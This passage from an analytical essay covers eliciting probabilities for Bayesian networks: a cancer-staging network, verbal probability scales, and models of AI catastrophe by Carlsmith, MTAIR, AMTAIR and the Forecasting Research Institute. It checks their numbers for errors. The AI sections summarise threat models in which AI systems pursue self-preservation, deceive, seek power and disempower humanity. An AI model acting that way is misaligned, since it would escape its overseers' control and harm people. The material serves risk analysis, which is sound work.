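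The group also told the doctors that rough answers would do, and that it would later vary each probability to see how much it affected the network's results and ask again only about the ones that mattered. This was reasonable, since according to *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, only 206 of the 932 probabilities in a slightly later version had an influence before anyone entered facts about a patient, although entering those facts changes which ones have an influence.

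The doctors themselves proposed another shortcut. After giving the four probabilities for polypoid tumours, they said that patients with ulcerating tumours of the same length were "10% worse off". The group took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth would have been one level deeper. If the probabilities for polypoid tumours are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, from shallowest to deepest, then those for ulcerating tumours are 0.18, 0.29, 0.39 and 0.14. The group called such statements trends and used them to calculate 241 of the 900 probabilities. Like noisy-OR, a trend reduces the number of questions by assuming a simple relationship between rows.

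### Where the seven words came from

Renooij and Witteman (1999), in *Talking probabilities*, wanted a scale with words that people use, so they asked 53 students and staff to list the probability expressions they used. The lists contained 144 different expressions, 95 of which came from only one person. Seven expressions appeared on at least 15 lists, and the most common was "possible", on 38. None of the seven stood for an even chance, so the researchers added "undecided".

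To find out how far apart the words were, the researchers asked 84 other students to compare them two at a time. The students marked how similar each pair was on a 10 cm line from "exact same" to "completely different". A statistical procedure then turned these judgments into a number for each word, so the students did not have to supply numbers themselves. It placed the words on a single scale that fit the judgments as closely as possible, with "impossible" fixed at 0 and "certain" at 1.

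This put "probable" at 0.86, "expected" at 0.79, "uncertain" at 0.25 and "improbable" at 0.16. It also put "possible" at 0.86, which is far too high for a word that Kent wouldn't give a number. Most students had marked "possible" and "impossible" as completely different, which pushed "possible" towards the opposite end of the line from "impossible", so Renooij and Witteman dropped the word. They also replaced "undecided", which came out at 0.38, with "fifty-fifty", which people hadn't often listed or compared with the other words. They admitted that this "seems cheating". Finally, they adjusted the numbers by hand, such as by lowering "expected" to 75%.

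The papers on the cancer network give a simpler account, which lists "fifty-fifty" among the seven most common expressions and doesn't mention "possible". At least in the middle, the scale is therefore based on less evidence than a reader of those papers would think.

Renooij and Witteman tested the finished list. They asked 123 people to make decisions such as whether to prescribe a drug to a patient who might be allergic to it, and left out the answers of about a dozen who had misunderstood the task. The description gave the chance of an allergy either in words or as the matching number. People made much the same decisions either way, except that in one situation the ratio of yes to no answers differed fourfold between "uncertain" and "25%". Some people may take "uncertain" to mean anything short of certain. The difference appeared only when the words were in random order, which is a good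 reason to show experts the whole scale in order.

The two doctors also had trouble with "improbable", which they took to mean 5% or less rather than the scale's 15%. Oncologists rarely tell a patient that something is impossible, so they use "improbable" for events that almost never happen. Because the scale also showed numbers, the doctors noticed the difference and put their marks lower down. If they had answered only in words, the group would have entered a probability at least three times too high.

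### How fast the doctors really were

Van der Gaag and colleagues give a rate of 150 to 200 probabilities an hour in 1999 and 150 to 175 in 2001. Both figures are impressive after a year of failure, but the 2001 figure excludes the time spent on explanation and instruction. The doctors directly assessed 659 probabilities in five interviews of about two hours each, or about 66 an hour. The remaining probabilities were derived from the trends.

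Many of these answers were also easy, since 364 of the 659 were exactly 0 or 1, including 144 for a node that only applies the official definitions of the cancer's stages. The doctors had to choose a number between 0 and 1 for the other 295.

The researchers spent about ten hours preparing for each interview and another two to five hours processing the answers. This came to six to seven and a half hours of work for every hour of interview. A program that writes the questions from the diagram could save much of this time.

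In a written evaluation, the doctors said they were very comfortable with the method and found it much easier than any they had tried before. They used words when they were unsure and numbers when a situation was familiar, and they relied more on numbers as the interviews went on. But they had co-written both papers, had a year of practice by the time of the evaluation, and were comparing the method with ones they had disliked. We can conclude that two motivated experts can answer hundreds of questions this way without finding it unbearable, which the standard methods had not achieved.

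The scale seems to have influenced the answers. About 20% of the doctors' direct answers between 0 and 1 were exactly at one of the marked numbers. Across the whole network, 15% and 85% were among the ten most common answers, while the rounder 20% and 80% were not.

A bigger problem for catastrophe models is that the scale has no mark between 0 and 15%. The doctors said they never wanted to express very extreme probabilities, yet the most common answers they gave directly, apart from 0 and 100%, were 5%, 10% and 2%. On a short printed line, 2% and 4% are almost the same point, but replacing 2% with 4% doubles the product of a chain of probabilities. The label "(almost) impossible" at 0 is also risky. If a table gives an event a probability of exactly zero in some situation, no evidence can raise it there, so the modeller needs to know whether the expert meant "impossible" or "almost impossible".

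### Checking the answers against patients

The group could test the doctors' answers against the old hospital records, which it hadn't used to fill in the tables. From the records, it could estimate 368 of the 900 probabilities. For 250 of these, or 68%, the doctors' answer was within the 95% confidence interval of the estimate. This is a weak test because the intervals were 25 percentage points wide on average, so an answer could often be ten points off and still pass. It also isn't entirely independent, because the same doctors had treated the patients in the records, though many years earlier.

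The trends did worse. Of the 23 the group could check, only nine matched the records in both direction and size. Many of the comparisons involved very few patients, so this doesn't show that the other 14 were wrong.

The group also tested the network as a whole. They entered each patient's symptoms and test results, noted which of the six stages the network gave the highest probability, and compared it with the stage in the records.

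| Test | Patients | Correct stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 155 | 94 (61%) |
| 2001, first attempt | 156 | 80 (51%) |
| 2001, after corrections | 156 | 132 (85%) |

Always guessing the most common stage would have been right for about 30% of patients, so even the worst of these results is much better than that. Van der Gaag and colleagues don't explain why the first result in 2001 was lower than the one in 1999.

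The rise from 51% to 85% came mostly from correcting the patient data and extending the network, rather than from eliciting better probabilities. The group examined the patients whose stage the network had got wrong and found that the recorded stage was incorrect for ten of them. The records also often stated whether the cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes without naming the test that had shown it, so the group had nowhere to enter this information. They corrected the stages, added three nodes to the network for the missing tests and entered the missing facts. More than half of the improvement came from a single stage, IVA, for which the network was right about 6 of 42 patients before the changes and 35 of 39 afterwards.

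The 85% is probably too optimistic, because the group tested the repaired network on the same patients who had shown them what to repair. The exercise was still useful because it revealed that the diagram was missing some nodes, which even careful questioning about the existing nodes would not have done.

### Would another scale have worked as well?

The Utrecht group changed almost everything at once. They replaced notation with text, gave each question its own line, added words to the scale, grouped the questions and told the doctors not to worry about precision. The doctors also had more practice. The new method succeeded, but we can't tell which changes were necessary, or whether a scale with only numbers would have done worse.

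Witteman and Renooij (2002), in *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale*, tested the scale separately. They gave 107 students eight probability puzzles with known answers and five minutes to estimate those answers. About half used the scale with words and numbers, and the rest used the same scale without the words. In one puzzle, the students estimated the chance that at least two people in a group of 20 share a birthday, which is about 41%.

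The words did not significantly affect accuracy, but they made the students more certain. Average certainty, rated from 1 to 5, rose from 2.92 to 3.45 among arts students and from 3.33 to 3.69 among mathematics students. Witteman and Renooij had predicted this and regarded it as support for the scale. It could equally be a drawback, since people who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be less willing to reconsider a bad answer.

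An informal comparison of the scales, in which expert chess players estimated their chances of winning from given positions, found no differences in the estimates, confidence, time taken or ease of use. A later survey of general practitioners by Witteman, Renooij and colleagues also found no difference in the estimates between scales with words, numbers or both. The least experienced doctors preferred words and the most experienced preferred numbers. The combined scale is therefore a sensible choice for keeping different experts comfortable, but there is little reason to expect better probabilities from it.

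### Taking the numbers from a published table

In *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence*, Smit, Lagnado and colleagues (2016) built a network about a criminal appeal from the case documents, which described likelihoods in words. They took the numbers from a published table instead of having experts mark a scale. The table assigns 0.9 to 0.99 to "very likely", 0.66 to 0.9 to "likely", 0.1 to 0.33 to "unlikely" and 0.01 to 0.1 to "very unlikely".

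A court had convicted a man of attempting to murder his baby. The prosecution said that a sound on the recording of his emergency call was him scraping the baby's blood off a wall. The defence later suggested that he had been rubbing his face. The blood was on an upstairs wall, but the defence's audio expert found a second, similar sound at a moment when a downstairs television could also be heard.

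Using a table like this assumes that the lawyers, police officers and expert in the case meant the same thing by "very likely" as the table's author did. Smit and colleagues also had to choose one number from each range, such as 0.95 for "very likely", and put numbers on comparisons that the table doesn't cover. For example, they thought the television was "a lot more likely" to be inaudible than audible if the man was scraping the wall upstairs, so they entered 0.1 as the probability that it would be audible.

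This choice can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same evidence. In one example, the probability that the man was scraping the wall starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.68 with the two sounds and to 0.77 with the expert's finding that they are similar, then falls to 0.45 with the television. The calculation uses 0.1, which is on the border between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" in the table. If we repeat it with 0.33, the top of the range for "unlikely", the final probability is 0.70. With 0.01, the bottom of the range for "very unlikely", it is 0.17.

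Smit and colleagues call the translation "still subjective" and present the numbers as an illustration. They left the probabilities they had no basis for as variables. One was the probability that two different activities would produce similar sounds. With another unknown set at 0.5, the evidence favoured the defence if this probability was below about 0.35 and the prosecution if it was higher. The defence's own expert evidence could therefore have hurt the defence. They recommend experiments to measure how similar the two sounds are. Using the network to identify such experiments is much better than using it to calculate a probability of guilt from guessed numbers.

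### Agreeing on the words beforehand

A modeller who can talk to the experts doesn't have to rely on somebody else's table. Renooij and Witteman cite earlier research in which each person interpreted probability words fairly consistently, but interpretations varied much more between people. This suggests making a separate table for each expert. Asking the two oncologists what they meant by "improbable" would have taken only a few minutes.

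Fleiner and Vennekens propose that an expert and an AI system develop such a table together in three phases:

1. Both use only words, starting from an existing list and adding words where the expert needs finer distinctions. An inspector who looks for defects that occur 0.05% of the time needs several words for "unlikely" and hardly any for "likely".
2. Once there is enough evidence about what the expert's words mean, the system starts to give numbers while the expert continues to use words.
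3. The expert switches to numbers too, and goes back to put numbers on earlier statements.

They also review ways to record what a phrase means to one person. The simplest is a membership function, a curve that shows how well the phrase fits each probability. An oncologist might say that "improbable" fits perfectly from 2% to 5% and doesn't fit at all at 0% or above 10%. Joining these points with straight lines gives a curve with a flat top, on which 7.5% fits half as well as 5%. The expert can adjust the curve by dragging its corners on a screen. A curve of this shape can't represent a word with two separate meanings, such as "uncertain" for someone who uses it for both even chances and low ones.

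The roulette method of the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a set of materials for interviewing experts, can handle such a word. The expert places chips in columns that stand for ranges of probability, with more chips where the word fits better, and the chips can form two piles.

Another approach, the Rational Speech Act model, is to interpret a phrase in light of what the expert could have said instead. Suppose one of three people is wearing a hat and glasses, another only glasses, and the third neither. If you tell me your friend is the one with glasses, I will probably pick the one wearing only glasses, because you would have mentioned the hat otherwise. Similarly, an expert who calls an event "possible" probably doesn't consider it "likely", or they would have used that word. This works only if the expert and the modeller both know which phrases are available, so the modeller should show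 the expert the full list before the first question.

Fleiner and Vennekens present this as a concept and did not test it on experts. A personal table could mislead if the expert agreed on the words' meanings while discussing everyday events but used them differently for disasters. A modeller also can't make a table for an author who isn't available to answer questions.

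## Case reports: turning written arguments about AI catastrophe into numbers

A modeller working from a published argument usually can't ask its author what "likely" means, so the easiest argument to model is one that already includes the author's numbers. For AI, the best-known example is Carlsmith's 2021 report.

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over humans. Carlsmith gave the following probabilities for the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier premises hold:

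| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways | 0.65 | 0.135 |
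| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He also defined some vague words. In the fourth premise, "high-impact" means roughly more than a trillion dollars of damage, so people who answer the question are at least thinking about the same event.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note did not include new probabilities for the six premises, so a modeller updating them has to guess which ones changed.

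Even explicit numbers can be copied incorrectly. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists Carlsmith's six probabilities twice, once in the main text and once in the footnotes. The main-text probabilities multiply to 0.064 and those in the footnotes to 0.045, although the paper gives a total of about 5% for both. Neither list matches the numbers above. Carlsmith's report exists in several versions with slightly different estimates, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the footnotes also omit the premise about incentives.

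### Agreeing on the concepts first

Few texts on AI risk give a number for every step. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a project, led by David Manheim and colleagues, that tried to map the whole debate. It builds on an earlier diagram of the main points of disagreement by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The team planned to start with a map without numbers, in which hypotheses lead to disputed propositions and then to catastrophe scenarios. They would then add probabilities in Analytica, a modelling program, so that users could change an assumption and see how the risk changed.

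The team wanted to sort out the concepts with experts before asking for any probability. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the project grew out of frustration that people in AI safety used the same words to mean different things. Suppose one expert thinks an "aligned" system is one that follows instructions, and another thinks it is one that shares human values. If a modeller asks both how likely developers are to build an aligned system, they will estimate the probabilities of different events, so the average of their numbers won't be an estimate of either.

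Work on the map got much further than work on eliciting the probabilities. The 2022 report presents the map and a first version of the software, which can take in probability estimates, but it does not give a full set of estimates from experts.

Later MTAIR work combined Carlsmith's chain, used as an "inside view" (an estimate built up from the details of the case), with "outside views", such as how often earlier technologies had transformed society. Because experts on AI disagree so much, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses one distribution for uncertainty about the outcome and another for the variation among experts. People who discussed the post recommended giving the outside views more weight than the model's default. The final probability therefore depends on a weight that someone has to choose and that doesn't come from any of Carlsmith's premises.

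*Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that formalising one argument in this way took 200 to 400 hours of expert time, including consultation, elicitation and checking.

### From prose to a diagram

In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) aimed to have language models do most of this work. Meyer's prototype, AMTAIR, uses GPT-4 and Claude. It first extracts the structure of the argument and then adds the probabilities, so a person can check the diagram before it contains any numbers.

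In the first stage, a language model reads the text and writes an outline in a notation called ArgDown. Each event has its own line, with its causes indented below it:

```
[Existential_Risk]
 + [Power_Seeking_Behavior]
   + [Intelligence_Explosion]
     + [AGI_Development]
```

An ordinary program then turns the indentation into arrows. It makes each node a parent of the nearest less-indented node above it, so the arrows in this example run from the bottom line to the top.

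People normally use ArgDown to show which claims support which conclusions, but AMTAIR uses it to show which events cause which. Support and causation are easy to confuse. Wet grass is good evidence of rain but doesn't cause it, and a model that draws the arrow from wet grass to rain will generate the wrong questions.

The thesis appendix *Prompt Engineering* describes this mistake among the early failures. The first prompt only asked the model to extract the argument as a directed graph, and the output was chaotic. With a more detailed prompt, the model invented nodes to make the argument complete and mixed up causes with logical support. The results became more consistent when Meyer explained the purpose of the task and told the model to reveal the structure already in the author's thinking.

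The final prompt takes the model through five steps: analysing the document, listing the variables, finding the causal links, converting them to ArgDown and checking the result. It also instructs the model to capture any feedback loops without using cycles. A standard Bayesian network can't represent a feedback loop faithfully this way, so the model has to leave out part of the loop.

There is often more than one reasonable diagram. *The Validation Frontier*, another appendix, gives the example of a short passage stating that advanced AI systems "will likely pursue" goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and that without careful alignment this could be catastrophic. One reader draws a chain of three nodes, from advanced AI to these goals to catastrophe. Another draws five nodes, with self-preservation, resource acquisition and failed alignment as separate parents of catastrophe.

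The appendix treats both diagrams as legitimate, but they lead to very different questionnaires. With yes/no nodes, the chain needs 5 probabilities and the other diagram needs 14. The phrase "will likely pursue" also has to supply the probability for one arrow in the chain and two in the other diagram.

### Eighteen questions for seven numbers

In the second stage, AMTAIR generates a question for each state of each node, without any conditions and then for every combination of the parents' states. The questions look like this:

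```
What is the probability for Sprinkler=sprinkler_TRUE if Rain=rain_TRUE?
```

This question arises because Meyer's version of the lawn example also has an arrow from rain to the sprinkler, since people rarely water the lawn in the rain. The conditional questions about the grass list the states of both parents after the "if". The program generates 18 distinct questions for this network: two about rain, six about the sprinkler and ten about the grass. Seven answers are enough to specify the network, although Meyer describes the 18 questions as exactly those needed.

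Nine of the other eleven questions only repeat an earlier one with "true" changed to "false", and the remaining two ask for the unconditional probabilities of the sprinkler and the wet grass.

For Carlsmith's argument, the first stage produced a diagram with 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and the generator wrote over 100 questions. One of them begins "What is the probability for Corrective_Feedback=corrective_feedback_EFFECTIVE" and then adds two conditions in the same notation. In plain English, the question is how likely society is to correct its mistakes if it has seen smaller failures first and AI capabilities are growing very fast. The original wording is hard to read and puts the event before the conditions. The Utrecht group had to abandon notation like this before the two oncologists could answer comfortably. It may not be a problem for a language model, but a person who checks the model's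 answers has to read the same questions.

The answers to some questions follow from a definition. A system is an APS system if it has all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the table for that node contains a 1 in one row and a 0 in the other seven. The program still generates 16 conditional questions about it. The Utrecht group's network had a similar node for the official stages of cancer. A generator could avoid many questions by letting the modeller mark such nodes as definitions.

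The output format adds to the confusion by calling unconditional probabilities "priors" and conditional ones "posteriors". A prior usually means what someone believes before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior means what they believe afterwards. If you see wet grass and raise your probability of rain from 0.20 to about 0.35, then 0.35 is a posterior. AMTAIR also uses the word for the probability of wet grass given rain, which is only an entry in a table. Experts already tend to confuse P(A | B) with P(B | A), and these labels make that more likely.

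### Who answers the questions

AMTAIR is meant to get its probabilities from the text, but its second prompt opens with "You are an expert in probabilistic reasoning and Bayesian networks" and tells the model to "estimate" the probabilities of each state. The published template has slots for the questions and the outline, but none for the original document. A model that receives only this prompt would have to answer from the outline and its general knowledge, so it would be giving its own expert judgment rather than reporting the probabilities in somebody else's argument.

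It isn't clear how closely Meyer followed this procedure. The notebook published with the thesis has headings for preparing the second request, sending it to a language model and saving the answers, but no code under them. The next step loads a file with the probabilities already filled in. According to the notebook, the current implementation focuses on such prepared files and leaves extraction directly from natural language to future work. The chapter on AMTAIR, however, describes a language model that took Carlsmith's explicit estimates where it could and inferred "reasonable values" elsewhere.

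Most of the values must have come from elsewhere. Twelve of the 23 nodes alone require 38 numbers, while Carlsmith gave probabilities for six premises. The node for deployment shows what the additions look like. Its two parents are the incentives to build APS systems and whether AI systems deceive people:

| Incentives | Deception | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| strong | yes | 0.90 |
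| strong | no | 0.75 |
| weak | yes | 0.60 |
| weak | no | 0.30 |

These numbers are plausible and rise in the expected direction, but none of them is among Carlsmith's six estimates. Meyer writes that the colours in the finished diagram show which factors Carlsmith considers likely, although many of them must reflect a language model's guesses. A modeller could avoid this confusion by recording whether each number came from a sentence in the text, a translation of a phrase or a guess by the language model.

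Repeating the extraction would also help. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a language model's choice of words. Meyer settled on 0.3 for the structure and 0.5 for the probabilities, so AMTAIR lets the numbers vary more than the diagram. If ten runs gave probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 for the same row, the modeller would learn that the text doesn't settle the question, which a single run can't show. The thesis therefore recommends multiple extractions, but the published Carlsmith network has a single value for each probability.

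Much of the time saved also comes from not consulting experts. Meyer expects AMTAIR to process a document in minutes, compared with hundreds of hours for an MTAIR model, but those hours include time spent talking to experts.

### What a coherence check would have caught

The published tables contain errors that a short program could have found. The program would start from the nodes without parents, apply the law of total probability at each later node, and compare each result with the unconditional probability in the file.

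The lawn example would have failed this check. The probability that the sprinkler is on should be 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322. AMTAIR's table lists 0.322 for the wet grass and 0.44838 for the sprinkler, so the two figures are evidently swapped.

Swapping them back doesn't quite fix the table, because the correct figure for wet grass is 0.45318. The difference comes from the row with neither rain nor a sprinkler. The chapter gives wet grass a probability of 0.01 in that row, but the notebook gives it 0, which leads to 0.44838. Somebody seems to have changed the row without recalculating the total.

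Meyer correctly says that all the probability distributions in this example sum to 1, but this doesn't rule out the swap, because 0.322 and 0.678 sum to 1 whichever node they belong to.

The same calculation turns up larger discrepancies in the Carlsmith network:

| Node | Probability in the file | Probability implied by the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 0.448 | 0.322 |
| Grass wet | 0.322 | 0.453 |
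| APS systems exist | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Alignment is difficult | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Power-seeking reaches the scale of disempowerment | 0.208 | at most 0.203 |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.198 |

For the last row, the file sets the probability of disempowerment at 0.208 and the probability of catastrophe given disempowerment at 0.95. It includes no other route to catastrophe, so the overall probability of catastrophe is the product, 0.198, about four times the stated 0.05.

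Whoever or whatever filled in the file probably multiplied too few of Carlsmith's numbers. After five premises, the probability of disempowerment should be 0.054, and 0.95 × 0.054 is 0.051, which agrees with his total. The file instead has 0.208, the product of only three of his numbers, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40. For misaligned power-seeking it has 0.338, which is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.65 and leaves out the third premise.

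For the APS node, the file gives advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness probabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, with no arrows between them. The network therefore treats them as independent, and their product is 0.51. But someone who thought the three properties tend to occur together could reasonably believe all three numbers and also put the probability of APS systems at 0.65. In that case, the diagram needs arrows between the properties, and the three numbers can stay the same. A program can report the mismatch, but a person has to decide whether to change the numbers or the diagram.

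The simpler test from the formal analysis checks only whether a node's unconditional probability lies between the lowest and highest entries in its table. It would have caught one of the six errors, the sprinkler's 0.448, which is higher than either of its conditional probabilities. The 0.05 for catastrophe passes because any value from 0 to 0.95 would.

Users see these errors because AMTAIR's diagram labels and colours each node with the stated figure instead of one calculated from the tables. The diagram therefore shows a 5% probability of catastrophe, which contradicts the tables.

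If we keep only the stated figure of 0.70 for deployment and calculate forwards through the network, the probability of misaligned power-seeking is about 0.26. The probability of catastrophe is then between 0.06 and 0.15, depending on how likely society is to correct its mistakes. This range is above the 0.05 that the network is supposed to represent.

Meyer also uses the model to assess a policy requiring developers to obtain a safety certificate before deployment. The policy might lower the probability of deploying a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%, a reduction of 76%.

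The network's own tables give a smaller effect. They still assign a 5% or 10% chance of misaligned power-seeking when developers withhold a system, so lowering the probability of deployment from 0.70 to 0.15 cuts the risk by about 65%. Using the stated probabilities for the other nodes or recalculating them gives nearly the same result. Some errors that make the overall estimate unreliable may therefore have little effect on comparisons between policies, though this is only one example.

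AMTAIR already had software that could do the calculation, a library called pgmpy, which Meyer chose partly for that ability. The chapter includes checking "probability consistency" among the program's steps, but the next chapter, *Discussion*, lists automated consistency checking as future research.

### Two human readers

To see how people would do the same job, Meyer asked Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer to extract networks by hand from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about how present and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. According to the thesis, both were experienced in formal logic and argument analysis. Each took four to six hours.

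Meyer's chapter reports nearly perfect agreement about the main nodes and how they are related, but differences of up to 30 percentage points in the probabilities, for example in the probability of nuclear conflict if AI has compromised political decision-making. People probably find it easier to agree that one thing affects another than to agree on how much. The finding supports Meyer's decision to separate structure from probabilities.

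A difference of 30 percentage points is large for a catastrophe model. If one reader assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of three steps and another assigns 0.7, the products are 0.064 and 0.343, more than a fivefold difference.

*The Validation Frontier* adds that the two readers' diagrams overlapped by about 85% on the main causal links and 70% on the nodes, and that their probabilities had a correlation of about 0.6. It also reports that AMTAIR's probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases. It does not list the probabilities, give the number of cases or explain how Meyer calculated the figures.

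Even with the data, these measures would be hard to interpret. Correlation measures whether two readers rank the events similarly, so two readers would correlate perfectly even if one always answered 0.30 higher than the other. A tolerance of 0.15 is also wide for rare events. If an expert says 0.05, an answer of 0.20 counts as a success even though it is four times as high.

The claim of close agreement on structure is also difficult to check. *Bucknall Case Study* includes two outlines that are almost identical, even in the wording of the descriptions. Apart from punctuation, the main difference is that one has "Corporation" where the other has "Cooperation". Two people working independently would be unlikely to write the same sentences. The appendix also gives "State-Corporation_Relations" and "Corporate_Power" as an example of different names for the same node, but the second name doesn't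 appear in either outline. The appendix may include one person's work twice by mistake.

The outline shows why the readers had trouble with the probabilities. Its top node, existential risk, has six parents and so needs 64 of the 108 numbers in the 15-node network. According to the appendix, the paper gives few explicit probabilities, so most of the 108 would have to come from the readers' own judgment. Noisy-OR would have reduced the top node's 64 numbers to 7, and it might have suited that node because several of the parents, such as a nuclear war that ends civilisation, would each be enough to cause an existential catastrophe alone.

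It is unclear whether AMTAIR ever processed this paper. The main chapter reports that it did, in under two minutes, but the appendix discusses how AMTAIR "would" handle the task and gives the same time as a prediction. Similarly, the chapter's summary of results describes what preliminary assessments "would likely reveal" and leaves comprehensive validation to future work.

The comparison shows that two readers could agree on a diagram and still disagree badly about its numbers. We can't tell from one pair how often this happens, or whether a language model's numbers would be closer to one reader's than the two readers' numbers are to each other.

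### From words to numbers

The chapters on method and design and the appendices on prompts and validation have no table that assigns a number to each verbal phrase. The design chapter names "linguistic mapping" as one way to obtain probabilities but doesn't explain it, and has a sentence about validation that belongs in a later section where the explanation should be.

*Context and Theoretical Foundations* comes closest, with a few values in its text:

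| Phrase | Value or range |
|---|---|
| highly likely | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| very likely | 0.85 |
| probable | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| significant risk | 0.15 to 0.45 |

The chapter attributes the ranges for "highly likely" and "probable" to research on how people express probability, but doesn't cite any. The range for "significant risk" shows that a translation can be useful without being precise. The chapter on AMTAIR treats the meaning of "significant" as less certain, and suggests that it could mean 10% in one context and 60% in another.

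Meyer first tried a fixed rule. *Prompt Engineering* reports that early versions translated "likely" as 0.7 and produced nonsensical results when authors used words in their own way. Meyer then gave probabilities a separate prompt that emphasised consistency and uncertainty. The language model now does the translation, and it may have a fixed rule of its own that nobody can inspect. With a published table, a reader who disagrees about "likely" can at least change the number and rerun the calculation.

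In the lawn example, one of the three input sentences is that when it rains, "we usually don't run the sprinkler", and AMTAIR enters 0.01 for the probability that the sprinkler is on when it rains. Most people would probably use a stronger word than "usually" for something that happens on 99 rainy days out of 100. AMTAIR also enters 0.2 for the probability of rain, although the input doesn't include how often it rains. Both numbers match the standard textbook version of the example, so the demonstration shows that the program can store and display a network, but not that it can get probabilities from prose.

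Meyer's other example is the statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", which the thesis attributes to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. Meyer suggests that reasonable readers might translate it as a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. This range is Meyer's suggestion, not a record of the two readers' answers.

The phrase is hard to turn into numbers partly because "intensify" describes a change. For an arrow from AI to cyber warfare, the modeller needs the probability of serious cyber warfare with the AI and the probability without it. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 would be an intensification, and so would a rise from 0.4 to 0.7. The word "intensify" indicates which probability is higher but not what either one is, and "may" leaves open whether they differ at all.

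## Tests of which questions to ask about a catastrophe and how to word them

A diagram determines which questions to ask, but somebody first has to decide which events belong in it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts useful to policymakers, tested one way of deciding. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute interviewed 24 people about AI, turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and measured how much the answers to some of them would change people's estimates of the risk of human extinction.

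A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that ends in one outcome, in this case whether AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The other nodes are events with specified dates that indicate this outcome is more or less likely. They don't have to cause it, so a tree can include warning signs.

### From an interview to a question with a definite answer

Of the 24 people, 21 were experts, most of whom worked on AI safety or AI governance. The other three were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in forecasting tournaments. The researchers found the experts through recommendations, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction from AI above 10%. Each interview lasted about an hour:

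1. The interviewer explained what a conditional tree is and asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100.
2. The interviewee named events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, and that would greatly raise this probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely.
3. The interviewee chose the best event, or combined several with "and" or "or", and made it more specific.
4. The interviewee gave a new probability of extinction, assuming that the event had happened.
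5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 for two later dates, usually around 2050 and 2070.

The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. They later regretted not also asking how likely each event was. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic but improbable events, and the interviewers thought their own technique might have encouraged this.

The experts' suggestions were too vague to settle, so a team of writers gave each one exact conditions. One expert had imagined AI locking many people out of "control of their own destiny" in some administrative domain, with an inadequate response from society. The finished question is answered "yes" if any of five listed events happens by 2030. These include AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in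 a democracy's national election.

The finished question omits society's response, which the expert had made part of the event. The writers sometimes removed such conditions to make a question simpler or its event more probable. The question is then easier to answer, but the expert may no longer learn what they wanted to know. At least twelve of the experts' suggestions also have no finished wording in the published list.

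### How much an answer would change a forecast

The **value of information** of a question is how much its answer is expected to change a person's forecast. Let U be extinction from AI and c the event in the question. The formula weights the change in each direction by how likely it is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in statistics:

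D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The most informative question possible would reveal whether extinction will happen. Its value is −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U)), and McCaslin and colleagues report the value of every other question as a percentage of this maximum. Without this adjustment, every question would score very low for people who think extinction is very unlikely.

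One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the administrative lockout at 0.5%. If the lockout happened, this person's estimate of the risk would rise to 10%. By the law of total probability, the estimate without a lockout must be (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1)/0.995, or about 0.05%. The rest of the calculation, with natural logarithms, is:

| | Lockout | No lockout |
|---|---|---|
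| Probability | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| New risk of extinction | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Distance from the old risk (D) | 0.367 | 0.00015 |
| Probability × distance | 0.00183 | 0.00015 |

The value of information is 0.00198, the sum of the last row. That is 25% of 0.00791, the maximum for a risk of 0.1%.

Suppose somebody with the same starting risk thinks an event is 40% likely and would double the risk to 0.2%. This event scores only about 4% of the maximum, although it is eighty times as likely as the lockout. The lockout scores so highly because half of the first person's total risk of extinction comes from worlds in which it happens.

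The same arithmetic limits how large an update can be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of the event at 40% can't coherently say that the event would raise the risk to 1%, since 0.4 × 0.01 is already 0.4%. The survey software checked for this and asked people to revise incoherent answers, which the forecasters often gave at first.

### Were the new questions better?

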